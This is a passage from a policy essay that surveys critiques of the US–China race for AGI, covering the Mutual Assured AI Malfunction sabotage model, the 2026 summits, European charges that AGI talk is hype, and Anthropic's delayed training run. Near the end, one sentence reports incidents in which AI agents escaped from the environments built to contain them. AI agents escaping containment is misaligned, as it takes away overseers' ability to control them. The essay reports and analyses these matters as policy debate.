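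Horowitz and Kahn object that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the race ends. They also doubt that progress will have a single decisive moment. A German engineer, Nicolaus Otto, built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but being first didn't let Germany shut out other countries. The most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose great innovation was in production.

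They worry more about adoption. They want Washington to train public employees to use AI, repair its data systems and spend billions on procurement, above all at the Pentagon. They cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production. If America raced for AGI and neglected adoption, it could have the world's best models and still fall behind countries that used theirs better.

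The point about definitions is sound, and it is a strong objection to a programme whose only purpose is to acquire AGI. It is a weaker argument that a lead in AI is worthless, because a country six months ahead in finding software vulnerabilities has a real advantage whether or not anyone calls its system AGI.

Racing to AGI may also hurt adoption less than the essay's title implies. Companies pay for most frontier research, and the same data centres that train models also run them for customers. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that money for chips, research and electricity helps with both racing and adoption. The conflict would be sharpest under the Commission's plan, because a top priority rating for AGI would push other buyers of chips and transformers, including hospitals and army bases, down the queue.

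Their technical case has aged worst. Writing just after GPT-5 had disappointed people, they said the best models still had the shallow reasoning of 2022's models. That was debatable then, and this year's mathematical proofs have shown it to be wrong. Their point that the models lacked continual learning was stronger.

Other Washington analysts reached similar conclusions without doubting the technology. A July 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) welcomed the absence of AGI from the White House's new AI Action Plan, calling AGI an arbitrary term that matters mainly to industry insiders. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, count at least five races with China. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they list inventing AI,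 bringing it into national security, bringing it into the economy, shaping the technology that other countries use, and avoiding a race to the bottom. A country could win the first and lose the rest. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and argue that the contest isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

Timing matters even to people who expect superintelligence eventually. According to an essay in Lawfare, a delay of a decade would change what the government ought to do now. This seems right. A crash programme makes sense if superintelligence is two years away, but if it is twelve years away, the money would do more good in universities, power lines and the training of engineers, which take longer to produce results.

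### Ding on who gains from an invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has supplied most of the history behind the argument for adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares two explanations of how industrial revolutions change which country is strongest. In the usual explanation, based on leading sectors, a country dominates a new industry early and turns the profits into power. Ding's explanation is based on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many industries. Their benefits take decades to appear, and he argues that the country that spreads these technologies most widely through its economy gains the most, wherever they were invented.

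Ding's strongest example is the decades before the First World War. Germany led the most advanced science-based industry of the time and made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economic power. He credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used to make products from sewing machines to bicycles. The United States had a much larger supply of ordinary mechanical engineers than Germany, though not better scientists. Those engineers were trained to common standards and could carry the methods from one industry to the next.

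Ding tells a similar story about Japan. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips would make it the dominant economy. It never did, and Ding points out that the United States was better at spreading computers through its economy, partly because its universities trained many more software engineers. He also emphasises the mechanics who put iron machinery to use in one trade after another during Britain's industrial revolution, when France had the more distinguished scientific schools.

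If AI follows this pattern, a Manhattan Project would spend money on the wrong thing. CNAS drew this lesson in a second commentary of July 2025. It argued that the countries that put inventions into widespread use will benefit most from AI in the long run, and that America should prepare for a long competition.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, though, and the theory depends on two conditions that AGI might remove. In Ding's cases, rivals could get hold of the invention. An American factory owner could buy or copy a German machine, but a rival can't adopt a system that a lab keeps for itself. His mechanism also depends on a supply of human engineers, and a capable enough AI could do the engineering itself, as insiders expect. Ding's history is a good guide to most of today's AI, which still needs people to fit it to each workplace, but a weaker guide to AI that doesn't.

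### What a lead would buy in a war

Economic power takes decades to build, but Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned with military force. His Gulf War example supports his case less clearly than he suggests. In a well-known 1996 article, the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that technology alone couldn't explain the coalition's tiny losses, because the Iraqis had also made elementary mistakes. Republican Guard crews sheltered their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which did not stop shells and showed attackers where to aim, and they failed to post scouts. These mistakes left them badly exposed to advanced weapons. Biddle thought a competent army facing the same weapons would have inflicted far heavier losses. Insiders might answer that a superintelligent adviser would improve an army's skill along with its equipment, but the soldiers would still have to train.

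Militaries also have to learn how to use what their engineers invent. Horowitz studied this in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies reorganised around it and used it far more effectively in the Second World War.

Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear deterrence is his most alarming and has the least evidence behind it. For it to hold, one side would have to find nearly all of the other's submarines and mobile launchers at once, and be confident enough in the result to risk its own cities. Edward Geist, a RAND analyst, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI would also help the side that is hiding, by fooling the other side's sensors with convincing decoys. No one knows which side would gain more, and a prudent leader would need to know before attacking.

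America has also held a decisive weapon alone before, but its nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, as the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. Later, American technological superiority did not win the wars in Vietnam or Afghanistan, where the other side was willing to suffer more for longer. Aschenbrenner could reply that America never tried to use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. That is true, and it suggests that an AGI lead would be decisive only for a government prepared to do what American governments have so far refused to do.

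Cyberattacks are the best counterexample to this scepticism. An AI that finds unknown flaws in an enemy's software needs no new factories and very little new doctrine, and the vulnerabilities that AI systems found in 2026 show that this advantage already exists. The advantage may not last long, because defenders can patch their software and rivals can catch up, but it could matter greatly in the first days of a war.

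In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays that brought international relations scholars into the debate. Its contributors include Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and the Stanford political scientist James Fearon. Fearon wrote an influential explanation of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. If one state is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. The belief that an AGI lead would be decisive therefore makes the world more dangerous, even if the belief is false.

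Two of the collection's editors, Mitre and Joel Predd, had already described in February 2025 what AGI might mean for national security. It might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", slowly shift power through the economy, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own, or make governments so nervous that they blunder into war. A government that prepares only for the wonder weapon would be poorly prepared for the others. Considering these possibilities is more useful than asking whether AGI is coming, because it gives the government things to do whether or not it comes.

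### Lindsay on prophecy and profit

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and war at Georgia Tech, is much ruder in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He thinks AGI talk resembles religious prophecy about the end of the world, with a golden age for the faithful, destruction for the rest, and even a date. In his view, opponents of AI fit the pattern too, since they want something to hold back the apocalypse.

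Lindsay finds the same problem in *Genesis*, Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. By his reading, *Genesis* predicts that AI will both determine world order and destabilise it, and that leaders will be unable to trust their intelligence reports while machines kill with great precision. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Lindsay jokes that this may be why people can use AGI to support any policy they want. The second example is weak, though, because a technology can make weapons more accurate and intelligence less reliable at the same time.

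Lindsay is more persuasive on motives. Defence contractors gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory, and AI firms gain from both hopes and fears about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang took out in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Wang then headed Scale AI, which sold data and services to AI developers and the Pentagon. The advertisement told the president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. People also lobby about real dangers, so these incentives don't prove the threat is imaginary, but they are a good reason for Congress to seek evidence from people who won't receive the contracts.

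Lindsay argues that someone must still decide what a war is for and what it is worth, even though sensors can observe, machines can act, and AI can now make predictions from incomplete data. He thinks this remains as human a job as it was in the Bronze Age, and he expects more automation to make armies depend more on such judgment. That is a strong reason to doubt that AI can run a war by itself, but a general who supplies the goals could still gain a lot from a better AI that plans and carries out the operations.

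Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", using a demanding definition of AGI as a single system that exceeds people at everything. He bases this estimate mostly on the philosophical claim that computers don't care about anything. Caring may be necessary for command, but the AI systems that proved theorems this year evidently did so without caring in his sense, so the claim doesn't justify near-certainty about the next fifteen years.

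### Superintelligence and sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, because they think superintelligence may be near and could give one state overwhelming power. Insiders therefore can't dismiss them, as they can Lindsay, for not believing in the technology. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and Wang had bought his advertisement less than two months before the paper came out.

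Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would try to stop such a project. A secret programme on this scale is hard to hide, since large data centres give off heat that satellites can detect and need thousands of workers whom spies can recruit. A rival that expected to lose everything could start by stealing information or quietly corrupting a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on power plants and finally to missiles. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in it because each could sabotage the others.

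The reasoning is easier to check in symbols. A rival has reason to attack when

q × p × D > C

Here *p* is the chance that the project would lead to domination, *D* is what the rival would lose if it did, *q* is the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *C* is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. If *p* and *D* are large, as people who want to race say, then the left side is large too, so their argument for racing also gives the rival a reason to sabotage the project. Someone who thinks *p* is tiny has no reason to race or to fear sabotage.

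Aschenbrenner sees this danger, and in a footnote he predicts a strong temptation to disable an enemy's computing clusters before that enemy gains a permanent lead. He hopes to manage the problem by offering the losers a deal once they know they can't win, but that is when they would be most desperate.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the stand-off more stable by agreeing on which acts would trigger a response, siting data centres away from cities and eventually allowing inspections. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by controlling chips and model weights, and to compete in ordinary ways, such as making more chips and drones at home.

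The weak term in the formula is *q*. Analysts at RAND, including Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the 2025 essays, doubted that deterrence would work as smoothly as the nuclear comparison implies. Nobody knows what superintelligence looks like shortly before it arrives, whereas everyone can see a nuclear explosion, and a government that strikes too early starts a war over nothing. Destroying a building also doesn't destroy a model that has been copied elsewhere or an idea that can be explained in an hour. Progress in algorithms makes this problem worse because a rival may need fewer and fewer chips to get the same result.

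Still, the case against a Manhattan Project holds even if *q* is uncertain, because a government that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of preventing its own defeat may well take that chance. People with short timelines ought therefore to find *Superintelligence Strategy* the hardest critique to ignore, since its argument doesn't depend on doubts about AGI.

### Schmidt tells the Valley to stop

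Five months later Schmidt sounded more like Horowitz and Kahn. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu, who researches China and technology for him, wrote in *The New York Times* that nobody could be sure how soon AGI would arrive and that Silicon Valley had become too enamoured of it. They argued that this obsession was alienating ordinary Americans and distracting companies from making good use of the models they already had. They warned that China cared much less about surpassing human intelligence and much more about getting people to use current AI.

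Horowitz and Kahn took this as a sign that AGI's champions were cooling. At the start of that summer Schmidt had said AI was under-hyped. But his positions can be reconciled. A person can believe that superintelligence may come soon, that a secret race for it would be dangerous, and that most of the benefits before then will come from adoption. Schmidt was still describing the San Francisco Consensus with some sympathy well into 2026, though he had given up the idea that everything else should be organised around the forecast.

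In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Henry Farrell, the political scientist who calls large models cultural technologies, treats the essay and new criticism of American chip policy as part of a broader change. A year earlier, he writes, the United States had appeared to have one coherent view of the world, in which its economic strategy was justified by the belief that AI would soon improve itself, so that denying China chips for a few years could settle the contest. If self-improvement is slow, the same policy mostly gives China time and a motive to build a chip industry.

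### Whether China is racing for AGI

Nearly all these critics say China is working to adopt AI while America chases AGI. Their main evidence is AI Plus, a plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025. It aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for an "intelligent society" by 2035 but sets no date for AGI.

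War on the Rocks, a national security publication, finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term. China is building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's are reportedly unused. Chinese AI companies also look more like commercial businesses than parts of a national crash programme. According to The Cipher Brief, Zhipu AI earns over 60% of its revenue from deployment services for businesses, and MiniMax earns about 70% from selling access to its models abroad.

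But some heads of Chinese labs say openly that they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's goal. In September 2025, a month after the AI Plus plan, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the company was aiming for superintelligence. Alibaba had already committed at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. War on the Rocks also notes that Chinese technologists have reason not to promote AGI, which the Communist Party sees as a possible source of instability, so public silence from others proves little about their aims.

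In April 2023 the Politburo also called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, and the next month Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. *Tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so readers can cite these statements as evidence of a Chinese AGI programme or dismiss them, depending on which translation they choose.

China may also emphasize adoption partly out of necessity. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl estimates that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. It would make sense for a country with so few chips to concentrate on using AI, whatever it believed about AGI, and it might change course if it had more chips.

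It also isn't obvious that China is good at adoption. Ding, whose theory many of the critics use, found in 2023 that China ranked much better on measures of inventing technology than on measures of spreading it, a gap he called a "diffusion deficit". Penetration targets may not close that gap, because a province could meet them by deploying AI agents that hardly anyone uses for serious work.

The contrast between American dreamers and Chinese pragmatists fairly describes official policy but oversimplifies the two industries. The Commission's case for a Manhattan Project still lacks the support it needs, because such a project makes most sense against a rival that has one, and ambitious Chinese companies short of chips don't amount to one.

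Chinese models are nonetheless close behind American ones. The Asia Society says the gap between the best models from each country has shrunk from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' systems, were Chinese. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public American ones. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months for open models in cybersecurity, where a lead has more military value. These comparisons leave out systems that American labs have not released.

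Kahl and the Asia Society infer from the short gap that nobody can hold a lasting lead, so there is little point in sacrificing much for one. Advocates of a race infer from the same gap that America must hurry. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, holds that the free world has to get to AGI first, and it observes that strategists who used to laugh at the subject no longer can. Who is right depends on whether self-improvement turns a lead of months into a larger one, as Aschenbrenner argues, before the follower copies the method. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic makes that possibility more serious than it was when most of the critics wrote, but it doesn't yet show a leader pulling away.

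### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

In 2026 the US government adopted a term from San Francisco, though with a different meaning. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he also again called AI safety warnings a hoax and said America was leading China "by a lot". He refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

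Many insiders would accept Trump's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. But he uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean all AI, including a chatbot that writes menus, so an official who talks about SI is not predicting anything. The new name makes the race's lack of a finish line worse, since by this definition both countries already have superintelligence.

The speech also showed how much the sides had moved since 2024, when insiders were urging Washington to hurry. By September 2026, several heads of American AI companies were asking for a coordinated slowdown because they feared losing control of self-improving systems, while the president wanted to press on. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about safety risks.

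Two days later Xi Jinping came to the White House and urged that AI remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. The American text uses the name Super Intelligence Dialogue for the talks, while the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside it, uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

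Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would presumably welcome such a channel, even a vague one. In the stand-off they describe, a government might mistake an accident at a data centre for sabotage, or an ordinary training run for a bid for domination, and a phone call could then prevent a war.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks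 included this, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Aschenbrenner had predicted that governments convinced of AGI's importance would be unable to agree on safety. The talks are only a weak test of that prediction, because neither side gives up any lead by keeping a person in the chain of command, and neither has promised to slow down, accept inspectors or limit what it trains. Still, the talks are some evidence against the idea that the two countries have nothing to discuss until one has won.

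The competition over chips continued that same week, when the Commerce Department tightened restrictions, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in overseas data centres. Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own.

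## European commentators on AGI talk as American hype

Many European writers think European governments put too much trust in San Francisco's forecast that AGI is near. Some call AGI talk marketing that helps companies raise capital and avoid regulation. Others call it a secular faith, with prophets and a promised end, or say that it serves American power by making Europe's dependence on American companies look inevitable.

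Critics often combine the arguments that AGI talk is marketing, that it is a faith, and that it serves American power, but the three are less consistent than they seem. An executive who is only marketing AGI doesn't believe in it, so the same executive can't also believe in it too much. AGI talk could also serve American power even if the forecasts were right.

### The letter to von der Leyen

The best-known quarrel began with a remark by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. On 20 May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". She was arguing for a more flexible budget and complained that 90% of the money is allocated in advance under a plan from 2019 and 2020, according to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber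 of commerce. She cited AI as something the planners couldn't have foreseen, and a much weaker claim would have supported her argument.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the European Commission for its evidence and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It named Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal.

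On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) puts the initial number of signatories at 73. They came from Europe, the UK and North America, and within days there were more than 200. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists psychologists, sociologists and ethicists among them, as well as computer scientists. A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces the letter's opening, in which the signatories say she relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also wanted the Commission to check companies' claims properly and take impartial scientific advice.

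A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year", only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That position is sensible but milder than what von der Leyen had said. The ICCL then noticed that at least one link in the Commission's disclosure had come from ChatGPT, and it complained to the European Ombudsman, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

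The signatories were right that a regulator shouldn't take its forecasts from the companies it regulates. But their account of the Commission's evidence mentions the three chief executives and omits Bengio, who doesn't sell chips or chatbots and has warned about the technology for years. One professor is weak support for a claim about the whole field, but his inclusion makes the evidence look less commercial than the signatories implied. Von der Leyen's forecast has also held up better than their letter. "Approach human reasoning" is vague, but AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in the year she named. The signatories could fairly answer that proving theorems is only one kind of reasoning.

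Believers in short timelines noticed the speech too. *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, took it as a sign that political opinion had shifted. The post interpreted von der Leyen as moving towards short timelines "based on what experts say". Three of her four experts ran AI or chip companies, so insiders who cited her as outside support were partly repeating their own forecast.

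Von der Leyen continued to listen to chief executives, though this time they were asking for restraint. In September 2026 she told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she also called on Europe to "pace the frontier". Cori Crider, head of the Future of Tech Institute, was unhappy to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale".

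### AGI as a sales pitch

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O'Sullivan that the magazine Noema published in December 2025, gives the fullest recent version of the argument that AGI talk is marketing. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, notes that people have long promised human-level AI in five to twenty years. He thinks the interval is convenient because it is short enough to justify enormous investment now and long enough that nobody has to answer for the result. A company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can also ask investors to overlook its lack of profits.

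He argues that warnings of extinction sell AI as effectively as promises do. The warnings make its builders look like reluctant guardians who need a great deal of money and very little interference. Investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs come, but the public is left with the sunk costs of data centres and industrial policy if they don't.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave with him, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan concludes that it was always about profit. The episode shows how little power the board had once it threatened the company's value. It is weaker evidence of what the employees believed, since someone who thought AGI was close might also have wanted Altman to build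 it.

O'Sullivan's claim about a constantly receding date doesn't fit San Francisco's forecasts well. A forecast that always stays twenty years away is suspicious, but insiders' forecasts have come down to two or three years, and a company that names a date that close will soon have to explain itself if it is wrong.

In France, Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create Apple's Siri, has made a popular case against the hype. In *IA génératives, pas créatives* (2025) and in testimony to the French Senate that June, he described AI as a box of tools, each good for particular jobs, and dismissed general AI as a Hollywood fantasy. Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher with a large YouTube following, then checked the testimony and found outdated and garbled figures. The toolbox description suited the AI of a decade ago, but it doesn't suit a single model that writes software, proves theorems and translates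 contracts.

Americans far from the Bay Area make the same case. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute in New York, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and vague that it takes priority over every other use of the money. The report notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. It also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed to meet its own goals after the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear of Japan.

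Mathematicians have also complained. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 warned that companies misleadingly use particular mathematical tasks to measure a model's general reasoning. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write it, described a "competition to the death" among the main labs, which were using mathematics to attract investors, according to Mind Matters. Within months the labs had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Harris may still be right about their motive, since real results can also serve as advertising.

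The claim that AGI talk keeps regulators away is harder to defend. O'Sullivan's own examples are President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risks, all of which governments created partly because they feared advanced AI. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that Brussels added a team of 38 officials in July 2026 to deal with AI's risks.

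O'Sullivan is more convincing when he says that AGI talk changes what governments regulate. They write rules for models that don't exist yet, while software already times the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and badly paid moderators look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, made a related complaint about von der Leyen's speech. He told Soares and Jahangir that she praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the industry to loosen Europe's digital rules.

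### Anthropic's shares and its delayed training run

O'Sullivan dismisses Anthropic's reputation for caution as "safety theatre". The best available test of that judgment is the company's conduct in late 2026, when it had a motive to exaggerate. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In a filing for the sale, Anthropic said it had reached its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The critics distrust statements like this one, which Anthropic based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

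But some of what Anthropic did makes little sense as salesmanship. Amodei called for an industry slowdown in September, when the company was about to ask the public for money. In November METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its research was speeding up, whereas a company exaggerating its progress would have overstated it. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, to improve security and its methods for making models behave as intended. The company also gave up revenue by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

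A sceptic can point out that Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days after the shares began trading, too late to affect the price at which the company sold them. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That is a good reason not to be very grateful for it, but a poor measure of Anthropic's sincerity, because the company can still lose ground to rivals who keep working during the delay.

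Amodei also wants binding rules for every frontier lab. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were trying to write rules in their own favour. The charge is plausible for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is less plausible for the proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, because that rule would most hurt the leading companies, including Anthropic.

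All this makes it unlikely that Anthropic's leaders privately think AGI is nonsense. Their belief could still be both sincere and very profitable, and O'Sullivan could argue that instead. But he would have to drop the charge of "theatre", because if boasts, warnings and expensive delays all count as marketing, nothing a company does could be evidence against it.

### Prophets and unbelievers

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God." He added that he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI.

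In a 2016 essay for Aeon, the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi made fun of two churches, the "Singularitarians", who await superintelligence, and the "AItheists", who are just as certain that machines can never amount to anything. He thinks AI separates successful action from intelligence. A dishwasher cleans plates without understanding them, and a language model can write a good letter without understanding it. In 2024 he said the excitement about AI resembled five earlier technology bubbles, including the dot-com boom.

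Floridi's account is consistent with this year's results, because he never claimed that a machine needs a mind to prove a theorem. But the account is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine that can do a lawyer's work threatens the lawyer's job whether or not it is intelligent.

In 2025, Will Douglas Heaven, who covers AI from London for MIT Technology Review, wrote the most detailed comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory, calling it the most consequential one of our time. He admits the analogy is imperfect and says he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's real achievements. He writes that such theories need a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future for those who uncover the hidden truth, and a hope of salvation, and he finds all three in AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

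Heaven also traces how the idea of AGI became respectable. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book that the researcher Ben Goertzel published in 2007. He told Heaven that he hadn't had a clear definition in mind or felt that he needed one. Much of the idea's later respectability came from an annual conference, a bestseller by Nick Bostrom and conversations with the investor Peter Thiel. This history is useful, but it can't show that the idea is wrong, because a fringe group with wealthy connections may still be right.

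Heaven's more serious argument is that believers in AGI keep their faith when they get bad news. He quotes Jeremy Cohen of McMaster University in Canada, who studied a group in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided that every death had been a kind of suicide. Heaven sees something similar in how people disappointed by GPT-5 predicted a later date for AGI and went on believing.

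A careful forecaster would also move the date back after a disappointing model, so moving it isn't enough to identify a faith. It matters more whether believers check their past predictions against what happened. Some do, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did when they graded *AI 2027* in public, but the immortals of Arizona did not. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that "we really don't have any evidence" for the idea that AGI is near and inevitable. At the end of 2026, it is very hard to say there is no evidence that AGI is near, though still easy to say there is none that it is inevitable.

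Heaven's complaint about definitions has held up better. As long as nobody agrees on what AGI is, believers can always say that it is still coming or has already arrived. He also describes talking to researchers who take AGI for granted and seem to know something he doesn't, though he says none of them has ever been able to tell him what that something is.

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech in Atlanta, also calls AGI a myth, but his argument is about the machines rather than the people who believe in AGI. He says that an AI's goals come from the people who build and train it, and that it can't take over anything without electricity and equipment that people control. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI rather than worry about an all-powerful one. He is right that AI depends on electricity, but his point about goals looks weaker after the incidents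 von der Leyen cited in September, in which AI agents escaped from the environments meant to contain them.

### Europe's dependence

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher at the University of Osnabrück, makes the harshest version of the argument about power. He connects the belief in a coming superintelligence with contempt for slow democratic institutions, and sees both in the alliance between technology billionaires and the Trump administration. His main example is DOGE, the office through which Elon Musk cut the American civil service. The AI Now Institute also saw in the debate about DOGE the idea that government must be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. But expecting AGI soon evidently doesn't commit anyone to dismantling government. Many people who expect it want a stronger state to control it, including the company employees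 who asked Washington this year for help in slowing AI down.

The practical worry for Europe is that officials who expect AGI to come from America will plan their budgets around American suppliers. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) note that the European Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expects the next frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter to von der Leyen, and Abeba Birhane runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. They also cite a speech on strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines now surpass people in intelligence and endorsed Nvidia's chief executive.

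The two also describe the burdens on Europe. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, and the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. These burdens are real, but AGI talk explains only some of them. The Commission was paying for American cloud services well before ChatGPT appeared, and Europe would need more data centres even to run ordinary AI.

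Europe's dependence on American AI became concrete in June 2026, when American authorities forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds, as The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026) reports. The EU had been negotiating for its cybersecurity agency to use one of them, Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in software. Von der Leyen responded by telling G7 leaders, with Amodei present, that Europe and the United States had to be strong partners.

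This supports the critics' fear but undermines part of their explanation. Europe was stuck because an American company had a model that Europe needed and Washington could switch it off, and neither fact depended on a myth. O'Sullivan prefers modest, locally governed systems, such as the Māori and Canadian projects that treat data as a community's property. These may well be better for the people who use them, but they wouldn't have helped an agency that needed to find holes in its software before an attacker did.

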